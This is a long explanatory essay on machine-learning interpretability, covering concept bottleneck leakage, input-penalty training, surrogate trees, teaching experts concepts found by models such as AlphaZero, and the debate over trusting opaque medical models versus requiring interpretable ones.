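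Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. The true value of the least informative concept predicted the grade with an error of 0.80. A joint model limited to that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten, so its single score must have contained much more information than the concept it was named for. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only kind that works as intended, because the second part of the model is then trained only on the experts' labels and never learns to use anything hidden in the scores.

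Leakage can occur even when the two parts are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a collection of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct value of both was always "no", so these values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A second network that received only the first network's scores for the two concepts still distinguished odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The score for "is a four" reflects how much a digit resembles a four, which gives some information about which digit it is.

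A missing concept makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues made up a task in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, then trained a joint bottleneck on only two of them. The true values of those two concepts give an AUC of 0.875, but the model reached 0.999 because its scores for them also encoded the third. They also tried adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot did not reliably hold it and sometimes held parts of the named concepts instead. A developer who added such a slot for information the experts do not know could not assume that S would end up there.

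### Measuring leakage and repairing it

Leakage does not lower a model's accuracy, so developers have to look for it deliberately. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, *task leakage*, as a predicted concept carrying more information about the answer than the true concept does:

I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > I(*C*; *Y*)

In the two-cue example, the true value of H carries 0.28 bits of information about the answer and the leaky score carries 0.64, so 0.36 bits have leaked. Another kind of leakage is *inter-concept leakage*, in which the scores for different concepts carry more information about each other than the concepts' true values do.

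*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure that ranks the true concepts by how strongly they correlate with the answer, then adds them one by one, starting with the weakest. At each step, it compares the accuracy achieved with the predicted concepts to the accuracy achieved with the true ones, and it averages the gaps in favour of the predicted ones. The measure is meant to catch cases such as a model that classifies people as male or female and has stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

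Such measures need true concept labels, and some also depend on how researchers estimate the information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its measure mainly on artificial data and found that the measure's stability varied with the classifier used for this estimate.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. In some designs, the second part of the model receives the concepts together with a *side channel*, a direct connection to the image. Developers add one to recover accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues point out that an expert's correction to a concept may then not take full effect, because the side channel may carry the same concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores lower because it predicts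 the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information about the answer. An explanation that lists them may therefore have nothing to do with the answer.

The simplest fix for leakage is to round each score to yes or no. In the two-cue example, this removes S completely, and accuracy drops to 80%. Rounding works less well with a long list of concepts, because many yes-or-no values can together describe an image in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless random concepts could do this.

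*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that training a score to predict a concept does not prevent the score from containing other information. It proposes a "minimal" model, whose training also penalises any information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself. Some earlier designs represented each concept by a list of numbers to gain accuracy. The paper argues that this tends to increase leakage, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) makes the same criticism in formal terms. The results in *Measuring What Matters* are consistent with this criticism. The design that used lists of numbers had task leakage of 0.098, nearly twice that of the ordinary bottleneck, although these figures come from a single training run.

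### Penalising the use of inputs that experts rule out

Experts often find it easier to name what a model should ignore than to list everything it should use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let them mark parts of the input as irrelevant and add a penalty to the loss:

L = L(answer) + λ × Σ (*A* × ∂ log *p* / ∂*x*)²

*A* is 1 for each part of the input that an expert has ruled out and 0 for the rest. The derivative measures how much a small change in a part of the input would alter the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. The penalty is therefore zero if small changes in the ruled-out parts have no effect on that sum.

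In one experiment, Ross and colleagues put a grey patch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. A network trained and tested without patches reached 96% on the test images. They report that penalising the network for relying on the patches overcame the problem.

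The method works best when the model has something else to learn from. In another test, a network could classify small coloured images perfectly using either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. It always learned the rule about the corners. When the researchers penalised it for relying on the corners, it switched to the top row, and marking as few as 50 images could be enough. When they penalised it for relying on either, it did no better than guessing.

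They also suggest a version for cases where nobody knows in advance what to rule out. It trains one model, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the first, and repeats this until accuracy drops. This suits underspecified tasks, because an expert can then choose among models that are accurate for different reasons.

To use the penalty, an expert must be able to mark the unwanted information in the image. A mask over a chest drain also covers the lung behind it, and no mask could remove the signs of race from an X-ray, since they appear in every part of the image. The penalty also applies only to small changes in the image, so a network might ignore a slight darkening of the drain and still react when the drain is missing.

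Ross and colleagues penalised reliance on the marked inputs rather than deleting them, because experts can be wrong about what is irrelevant. A penalised model can still use those inputs to some extent. On the coloured images, networks trained with a wide range of penalties used a mixture of both rules.

### Simpler models in the expert's vocabulary

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a second, simpler one to imitate it. This *surrogate* is often a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of questions that a person can read. As *Concept Tree* (2019) describes this approach, the original model still makes the decisions and the tree supplies the explanations. The tree's *fidelity* is the proportion of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model.

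Trepan, a method from 1996, builds such trees. When it has too few real examples to choose the next question in the tree, it generates new cases and gets the model's answers for them. Researchers later extended Trepan with an *ontology*, a formal map of which concepts in a field are more general than others, so that the tree would favour questions in terms people know. In tests in a financial and a medical domain, people found the trees built with the ontology easier to understand than those built without it. The trees built with the ontology matched the original network's answers nearly as well. A later study by the same group, with four different tasks, also measured how long people took to respond.

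These results concern how well people understand the tree. Whether they understand the model too depends on the tree's fidelity and on which cases the researchers used to measure it. In the two-cue example, a tree that uses only H has a fidelity of 74% on real patients, but 50% on made-up cases in which H and S vary independently. Trepan's made-up cases could therefore reveal that a tree often agrees with the model only because H and S are correlated in real patients, but only if Trepan can vary S. If the model detects S from the pixels of an image and the tree's splits come from an ontology that has no term for S, the tree cannot split on S.

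### What it costs to exclude valid information

Probes and completeness scores don't change a model's answers, so they don't reduce its accuracy. A bottleneck or a penalty can reduce accuracy by removing the cue that made the model worth using. The table shows what each method would do to the two-cue model if it worked perfectly, both where S is valid and at a new site where S is no better than chance.

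| What developers do about S | Accuracy where S is valid | Accuracy where S fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 50% |
| Bottleneck on H that leaks S | 90% | 50% |
| Bottleneck on H, rounded to yes or no | 80% | 80% |
| Penalty that stops the model using S | 80% | 80% |
| Surrogate tree that asks only about H | 90% | 50% |

If every mistake is equally serious, excluding S is better only when S fails for more than a quarter of the patients the model will see. At exactly a quarter, the unrestricted model is right 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of the time, the same as the model without S. If S is a hospital marker, which can fail completely at the next hospital, excluding it is an easy choice. If S is a real but undiscovered sign of cancer, excluding it would give doctors reasons they can follow but would lead to ten more wrong answers in every hundred.

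The leaky bottleneck and the surrogate tree keep the accuracy, but their explanations are given in terms of H, so the doctor cannot tell from them that the model will fail wherever S fails.

Before deciding whether to restrict a model to the experts' concepts, developers can use leakage to estimate how much accuracy they would lose. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing how well the raw concept scores and the rounded ones predict the answer. In the two-cue example, the gap is ten percentage points, which is the accuracy gained from information missing from the expert's list. When the gap is large, Mahinpei and colleagues recommend going back to the experts to revise the concepts. They give an artificial example in which domain knowledge turns a weak concept into several useful ones.

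## Teaching experts what a model has found

Experts can only list concepts they already know. If a model depends on a cue nobody has described, somebody has to find it in the model and teach it to the experts. In the two-cue example, an expert who learned to read S, the unknown cue, could be right 90% of the time instead of 80%. An explanation that cited S would then be faithful to the model and meaningful to her.

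Been Kim, the Google DeepMind researcher who led the work on concept activation vectors, pictures the problem as two overlapping circles. One contains people's concepts, their knowledge and the abilities that these make possible, and the other contains those of machines. The fact that a chest drain is a treatment may be only in the human circle, while S is only in the machine circle. Most explanation methods search the overlap, where McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in AlphaZero. Kim and her co-authors propose enlarging the human circle to include some of what only machines have.

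Hewitt and colleagues' favourite example of machine knowledge that humans lack is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised him and the commentators. Hewitt and colleagues think a general concept probably lay behind the move, and they note that nobody yet understands that concept.

Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts in the overlap would differ on close inspection, although the picture shows each concept as either shared or not. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this from a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They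 describe this as a drift towards alien representations. But the network may have finished using those concepts by the deeper layers, as with the concepts that faded in AlphaZero's later layers.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They published the study as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, after releasing a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

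AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out possible continuations. The search leaves a record of the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and of lines that it rated lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a preferred line often has more of some concept, such as active pieces, than an inferior one. They looked for a direction **v** in one layer's activity that behaves like such a concept:

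minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here **z**⁺ₜ is the layer's activity *t* moves into the preferred line, and **z**⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in the inferior line. Multiplying either by **v** measures how strongly the concept is present. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v**. Keeping this sum small forces most entries to zero, which makes **v** less likely to mix several ideas. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a usable version must require the preferred line to score higher by some margin. When a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is *convex*, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

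The team wanted ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in its training, so they used positions in which two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. A player rated 75 points above an opponent can expect to win about 61% of the available points in their games.

To decide which layers to search, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in the resulting activity. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The board positions themselves had 728 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions does not explain the difference.

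Schut and colleagues kept only the candidate concepts that they could teach to another network, which eliminated 97.6% of them. For each candidate, they collected more positions that satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but picked the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the teacher on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved its play on the concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have.

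They then scored the survivors for novelty:

novelty = error in rebuilding **v** from human games − error in rebuilding **v** from AlphaZero's games

Each reconstruction used the main directions of activity in its set of games. A concept passed only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games had the smaller error for every number of directions the team tried. This test removed a further 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

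"Novel" here means rare in grandmasters' recorded games. An idea might be rare in those games because opponents avoid it, even if grandmasters understand it. The inequalities also don't show whether AlphaZero chose a line *because* of the concept, since they require only that the two occur together.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four players were current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best continuation in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

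| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last figure as 44%, which is seven out of 16.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero put the bishop there one move later, after first using it to attack from further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. The advance weakened the Black king's defences so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called one of its ideas "not natural".

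Schut and colleagues had trouble stating what the puzzles for this concept had in common. They found connections with the named concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these fall well short of a definition. Chess players already knew each element, but AlphaZero combined them in a surprising way. The grandmaster apparently learned something from the examples that the researchers could not put into words.

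It is less certain how much the four players learned. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If the lessons had made no difference, at least eight of the ten changes would still be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But each change is a whole number, and with this split and average, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The gain may still be real, though the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

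The study also had no human control group, although the test with networks compared pupils that had seen examples of the concept with pupils that had seen random positions from AlphaZero's games. A grandmaster who had just seen a dozen positions where AlphaZero did not play the natural move might look harder for strange moves in the next set, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players at this level look for strange moves anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles would have tested this explanation.

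The failures are also hard to learn from. The preprint discusses a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, and the journal version suggests that poor results could come from harder puzzles, a concept that is difficult to teach, or a player overthinking. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so only one person attempted each concept, and a drop from, say, two puzzles solved to one could have any of these causes.

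Hewitt and colleagues write that the study by Schut and colleagues showed the concepts to be alien but learnable. Two of Hewitt and colleagues' papers share an author with the study. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which fits the numbers better.

### Discoveries that people could name

A concept is hard for anyone else to test if it exists only as a direction in a network and a set of puzzles. If people can name what the model found, they can measure it without the model.

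Fragment length, a feature used in a test for Alzheimer's disease, already had a name. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help to control genes, and used it to detect Alzheimer's from *cell-free DNA*, which is loose fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, investigated what the diagnosis depended on and described the work in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026).

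Probes could recover both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer. To find out which mattered, Goodfire trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits the model's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Goodfire then used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

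As a check, the companies built a simple statistical model from 11 measurements of fragment length in particular regions of the genome. They trained it on 81 people and tested it on 25 from a separate study, where its AUC was 0.78. Similar models that used only methylation, or only estimates of which cells the DNA had come from, scored 0.55 and 0.54. Because the test included only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.78 is wide, from 0.56 to 0.95. The companies were reporting on their own pilot, and they say that length might reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease. The simple model can show only whether length predicts Alzheimer's. To confirm that Pleiades relies on length, someone would have to alter the lengths and see whether its diagnosis changed.

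Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated a cue in fingerprints by training networks on simplified images. Forensic examiners had generally assumed that prints from different fingers of one person cannot be matched. In *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, the team first trained networks on unsimplified images to judge whether two such prints came from the same person, and these did clearly better than chance. Networks trained on simplified images then showed that maps of ridge direction preserved most of the signal, while maps of the small points where ridges end or split, which examiners traditionally compare, preserved little. The similarity was strongest near the centre of the print. It held for different pairs of fingers and different sensors, which makes it less likely that the networks relied on artefacts of the equipment. As with the filtered X-rays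 in the race studies, the networks trained on unsimplified images may have used something else.

Pathologists have learned to score a feature of bowel cancer that researchers identified using a model. For *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), researchers trained a model to predict survival from microscope slides, then sorted patches of the slides into groups that looked alike. The group with the highest risk score showed tumour together with fat, so the researchers called it the *tumour-adipose feature*. According to *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024), later work confirmed that pathologists can learn to score the feature and that it helps to predict patients' outcomes.

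That paper also compares the feature with a very similar sign that pathologists had discovered without the model, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue between them. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), a study of more than 4,000 patients, this direct contact was more common in those a deep-learning model had rated high-risk. Several signs that pathologists already used, such as poorly organised tumour tissue, were also more common in these patients.

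When people and a model find the same sign separately, their agreement is better evidence than either finding alone. But *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a review published in July 2026, found that every study of the human-observed sign had used past cases. The reason for the link is also unknown. The 2021 paper suggests that fat cells might help the cancer, or that the feature might reflect obesity or mark tumours with an irregular, invasive edge. Pathologists can recognise the sign and test its value without knowing the reason for the link.

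An expert's name for a feature is weaker evidence of what the feature responds to when only one person has supplied it. In *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images*, Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2019) used networks to reduce slides of prostate cancer to 100 features, from which they predicted whether the cancer would return within a year. The features gave an AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.744 for the Gleason score, the grade that pathologists assign, and 0.842 for both together. Tsuzuki, an expert pathologist, looked at typical images for the most important features. Some matched the patterns behind the Gleason score. Others showed cancer-free connective tissue, which was densely packed with cells in patients whose cancer came back and looser in the rest. Pathologists do not normally grade this tissue. The study did not test whether another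 pathologist could score its density and predict recurrence from that, so "dense tissue" may be only part of what the feature responds to.

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict from a defendant's police photograph whether a judge would order jail before trial. They then used an image-generating model to alter faces so that the predicted chance of jail went up or down, and asked many people to put the difference between the versions into words. Two of the descriptions, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", were associated with a lower chance of jail. Other people rated real photographs for these qualities, and their ratings helped to predict the judges' decisions even after the economists allowed for age, sex, race and facial traits that psychologists had already studied.

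This discovery is about the judges. No judge would cite a heavy face as grounds for release, and many would be dismayed to learn that it made a difference. The ratings do not prove that appearance affected decisions, because grooming, for example, may go with other things that a judge sees in court. Still, naming a cue lets a defence lawyer object to it, which nobody could do when it was only a pattern of pixels.

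### Whether new concepts need new words

Fragment length, ridge direction and tumour next to fat are all ordinary terms or short combinations of them. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such terms will usually be enough. They argue that people should coin new words, or *neologisms*, for machine concepts, as chess players coined "fork" and "pin" for patterns that would otherwise take a sentence to describe.

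Hewitt and colleagues argue that a useful word must be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, and a word as general as "thing" conveys almost nothing. Using a familiar word can also mislead people about what a model has learned. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new label, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. A new label would also help with "asthma" in the pneumonia model that Weld describes.

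One objection is that existing language can express anything, given enough words. People often learn new things through longer descriptions made of old words, so on this view researchers need only a method for producing such descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but reply that it would be long, awkward and hard to combine with other words. For example, people who had to describe a house each time, instead of using the word "house", would struggle to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

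In their reply, Hewitt and colleagues make a good case that new words are convenient, but they give up the stronger claim in their title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. If a description is possible, people can understand the concept without a new word, only more slowly. The chess study suggests a better argument. The researchers could not adequately describe their concept at any length, yet a player made progress from examples. A new word could at least refer to what those examples share, although, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, it would not explain what that is.

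### A word that works on machines

Later in 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught a language model new words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, the word's *embedding*. The team added one new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", where "~" stands for the new word, and paired each request with a response that had a chosen quality, such as flattery. They then trained only the new word's embedding to make responses of that kind more likely.

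They then asked the model what the word meant. It had never been given a definition, but its description of a word they had trained on deliberately wrong answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such definitions, the team replaced the new word in the request with its definition and checked whether the model behaved the same way. They scored each result on a scale from the model's ordinary behaviour (0%) to the behaviour in the training examples (100%).

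| Quality of the training examples | New word | Longer definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven qualities tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model had assembled the longer definitions from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions. They worked well on average, but the table also shows a weakness of the test, which is that a definition can pass by having a similar effect on one measurement. The definition for wrong answers, for example, told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, among other things. This scored higher for wrongness than the training examples did, but it isn't a good account of an ordinary wrong answer.

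Before training, the team gave each new word's embedding the values of an existing word, and some of the model's synonyms seem to describe that existing word. The new word for the quality "frequent use of 'like'" started from "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Requests for a "lone" answer had almost no effect, so the substitution test revealed the error.

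Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the team asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that was not part of the training, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. People do not use "lack" to mean "brief", and nobody has explained why the models respond as if it meant that. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Both models come from Google, so the shared meaning might come from something their training had in common.

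This complicates the hope that models will explain themselves in ordinary language. "Lack" was a correct report, in the sense that it had the effect Gemma's answer implied, but a person reading it would have learned nothing or drawn the wrong conclusion. A definition that passes a test on machines therefore also needs to be tested on people, for example by asking them to use it to sort new answers.

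The researchers had chosen these qualities themselves, so the new words mostly carried human concepts to a machine. One experiment came closer to carrying a machine's concept to humans. It trained a word for responses that a stronger Gemini model rated as more probable than a reference response, a quality that no human term describes. With the new word, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had five examples to imitate. A user could get such responses by using the word without knowing what the quality consists of.

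### What makes a concept teachable

The person has to be able to detect the concept, with an instrument if necessary. Nobody can see the length of a DNA fragment, but a sequencing machine can measure it. A person could not learn to detect a cue made of 163 faint signals, like the one in the earlier version of the two-cue example, even if each signal had a name. A computer could add up the signals for her, but she would then be relying on its total rather than combining them herself.

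The examples have to isolate the concept, because pupils learn whatever the examples have in common. If every X-ray in a lesson on a new sign of collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, doctors could learn to look for drains instead. Mixed examples with feedback would help, and so would pairs that differ only in the concept, like the altered faces in the study of judges.

The pupil also has to be able to learn the concept. Schut and colleagues, like Hewitt and colleagues, borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because AlphaZero's ideas were more likely to fall within their zone than within that of weaker players. The same concept may therefore be teachable to one expert and not to another. More time or the chance to try moves against AlphaZero might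 also have made more of the 13 teachable.

Partial learning may not be enough to be useful. Suppose an expert learns to read S correctly in a fraction *q* of cases, and her misreadings have nothing to do with whether S is right. If she answers as S seems to indicate, her accuracy is:

0.9 × *q* + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)

This exceeds the 80% she already gets from her own cue, H, only if *q* is above 87.5%. An expert who reads S correctly four times out of five has learned something, since by guessing she would read it correctly only half the time. But if she followed her reading of S, she would be right only 74% of the time. She would do better to keep following H and use S to judge how confident to be.

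A concept can meet all of these conditions without being valid. A shortcut can be easy to see, easy to illustrate and well within an expert's reach. An expert who learned it would also score higher on cases from the same hospital. But a radiologist who had learned to treat a hospital's marker as a sign of pneumonia would repeat the mistake at her next job. Teachers therefore need to rule out a shortcut before the lesson.

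## Relying on and justifying answers that experts cannot check

When experts cannot learn the cue that a model uses, they still have to decide whether to act on its answers. They cannot check the model's reasoning, so they need other grounds for accepting an answer. People disagree about which grounds are good enough.

Patients who take a prescribed drug are in a similar position. Few know how the drug works, but they trust that regulators have checked it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a 2022 discussion in which Boris Babic of the University of Toronto made this comparison while talking with the Harvard researcher Finale Doshi-Velez. Both thought that people overvalue explanations of how a model works. Doctors and patients often want to know whether someone has tested the model properly, which is a question about justification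 rather than explanation.

Explanations of complex models are also incomplete. In the discussion, a *partial view* model meant one too complex to show to people as a whole, so any explanation covers only a small part of it. Such an explanation may misrepresent the whole model, just as a close-up photo of a mountain may look flat.

### Trusting a track record

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's answer even if nobody can follow how the model reached it. Under their view, *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in believing a system's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Hospital staff could therefore trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a reliable system even if they could not reconstruct the calculation.

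They list four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result comes from the system's core features or from an artefact, such as a poor simplification. They can also look at how well earlier systems have worked in practice, and ask experts.

The history of medicine gives this view some support, because counting outcomes has sometimes been a better guide than a convincing explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a plausible theory implied that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them got more cancer, not less. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it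 worked.

Experts' doubts about a model may not be a good guide either. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at tasks like diagnosis and undervalue statistical methods, despite strong evidence that these methods often do better.

Durán and Jongsma also object to making trust depend on transparency. To make a complex model transparent, developers usually add a second program that produces something like a heat map. But users cannot follow the second program either, so they have no better reason to trust it than the first. This is a good objection to relying on post hoc explanations as the only safeguard, but it does not apply to a model that people can read directly.

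The most serious problem with relying on a track record is that it can go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign that a cancer is severe. If the factory closes, the model will start to overestimate the severity of cancers in that area. Doctors may not notice, because when a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have done harm, the patient recovers and the operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the mistake. They also point out that, unlike aspirin, which always works the same way, many algorithms change as they receive new data.

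A track record also applies only to the decision it was tested on. The pneumonia model that Weld describes accurately predicted which patients died under the usual care, but nobody had tested it for choosing whom to send home. Someone who relies on track records can therefore accept that using it this way would be dangerous, and blame the missing test rather than the model's opacity. But doctors noticed the problem from the readable plot for asthma, and without that plot they might not have known that they needed another test.

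Durán and Jongsma are most interested in the fourth kind of evidence, expert knowledge, but it is least useful when experts do not know the cue the model uses. In the two-cue example, the model follows S, so an expert who judged its answers by her own cue, H, would reject 26% of them, although most of the rejected answers are correct. Experts can still help in other ways, such as checking the labels and looking for ways a shortcut could have got into the data.

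### From believing an answer to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma limit their claim to believing a model's answer. Suppose a reliable model reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the model's answer, but its accuracy cannot determine what they should do.

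In the two-cue example, if the model's answer is "healthy" and H indicates "diseased", the patient has about a 31% chance of being ill. The model is probably right, but treatment is still the better choice if missing the disease would be more than 2.25 times as bad as treating a healthy person (the unrounded ratio of 69% to 31%). A doctor can therefore believe the model's answer and still reasonably decide to treat.

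Véliz and colleagues reply that we cannot always separate facts from values. A model that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth, and patients cannot question assumptions that nobody can see. Durán and Jongsma would have the system rank suitable treatments and list their risks and side effects, instead of recommending a single treatment. This gives patients a choice, but the ranking may reflect the same hidden assumptions. A model that only estimated the chance of each outcome would avoid much of the problem, because patients could apply their own values.

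The two papers also disagree about whether transparency is needed for belief. Véliz and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma claim their theory does not require transparency, but elsewhere call it necessary, though not sufficient, for reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that several critics questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

### Requiring models that people can read

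Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people often do not have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. She calls a model *interpretable* if its form is restricted so that it is useful to people or consistent with what they know about the field. A short list of rules is one example. She finds that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful variables, such as a person's age.

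COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, requires more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned list of three rules based only on age, sex and past offences. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

People can also correct a readable model more easily. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of their entries, more than half of the COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error, and a judge who sees only the score will not know. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%. But the team could interpret the results, so they found errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

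Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which developers must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and notes that this would probably rule out black boxes for almost all high-stakes decisions.

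The difference between the versions matters in the two-cue example. As long as nobody has identified S, the best readable model uses H and is right 80% of the time. Rudin's first proposal would then allow the opaque model, because no readable model is as accurate. The stricter version would probably forbid it, because a hospital could not prove that nobody will ever find S. Patients would then lose the extra accuracy that S provides.

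Rudin argues that if a black box can use a hidden pattern, an interpretable model might be able to find it too. Fragment length in the blood test for Alzheimer's disease is an encouraging example, because a simple statistical model could use it. But the researchers found it by first examining a complex model. This is consistent with Rudin's view, since she accepts that black boxes can be useful for discovery, but it does not help a hospital that has to decide what to do before anyone has made the discovery. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

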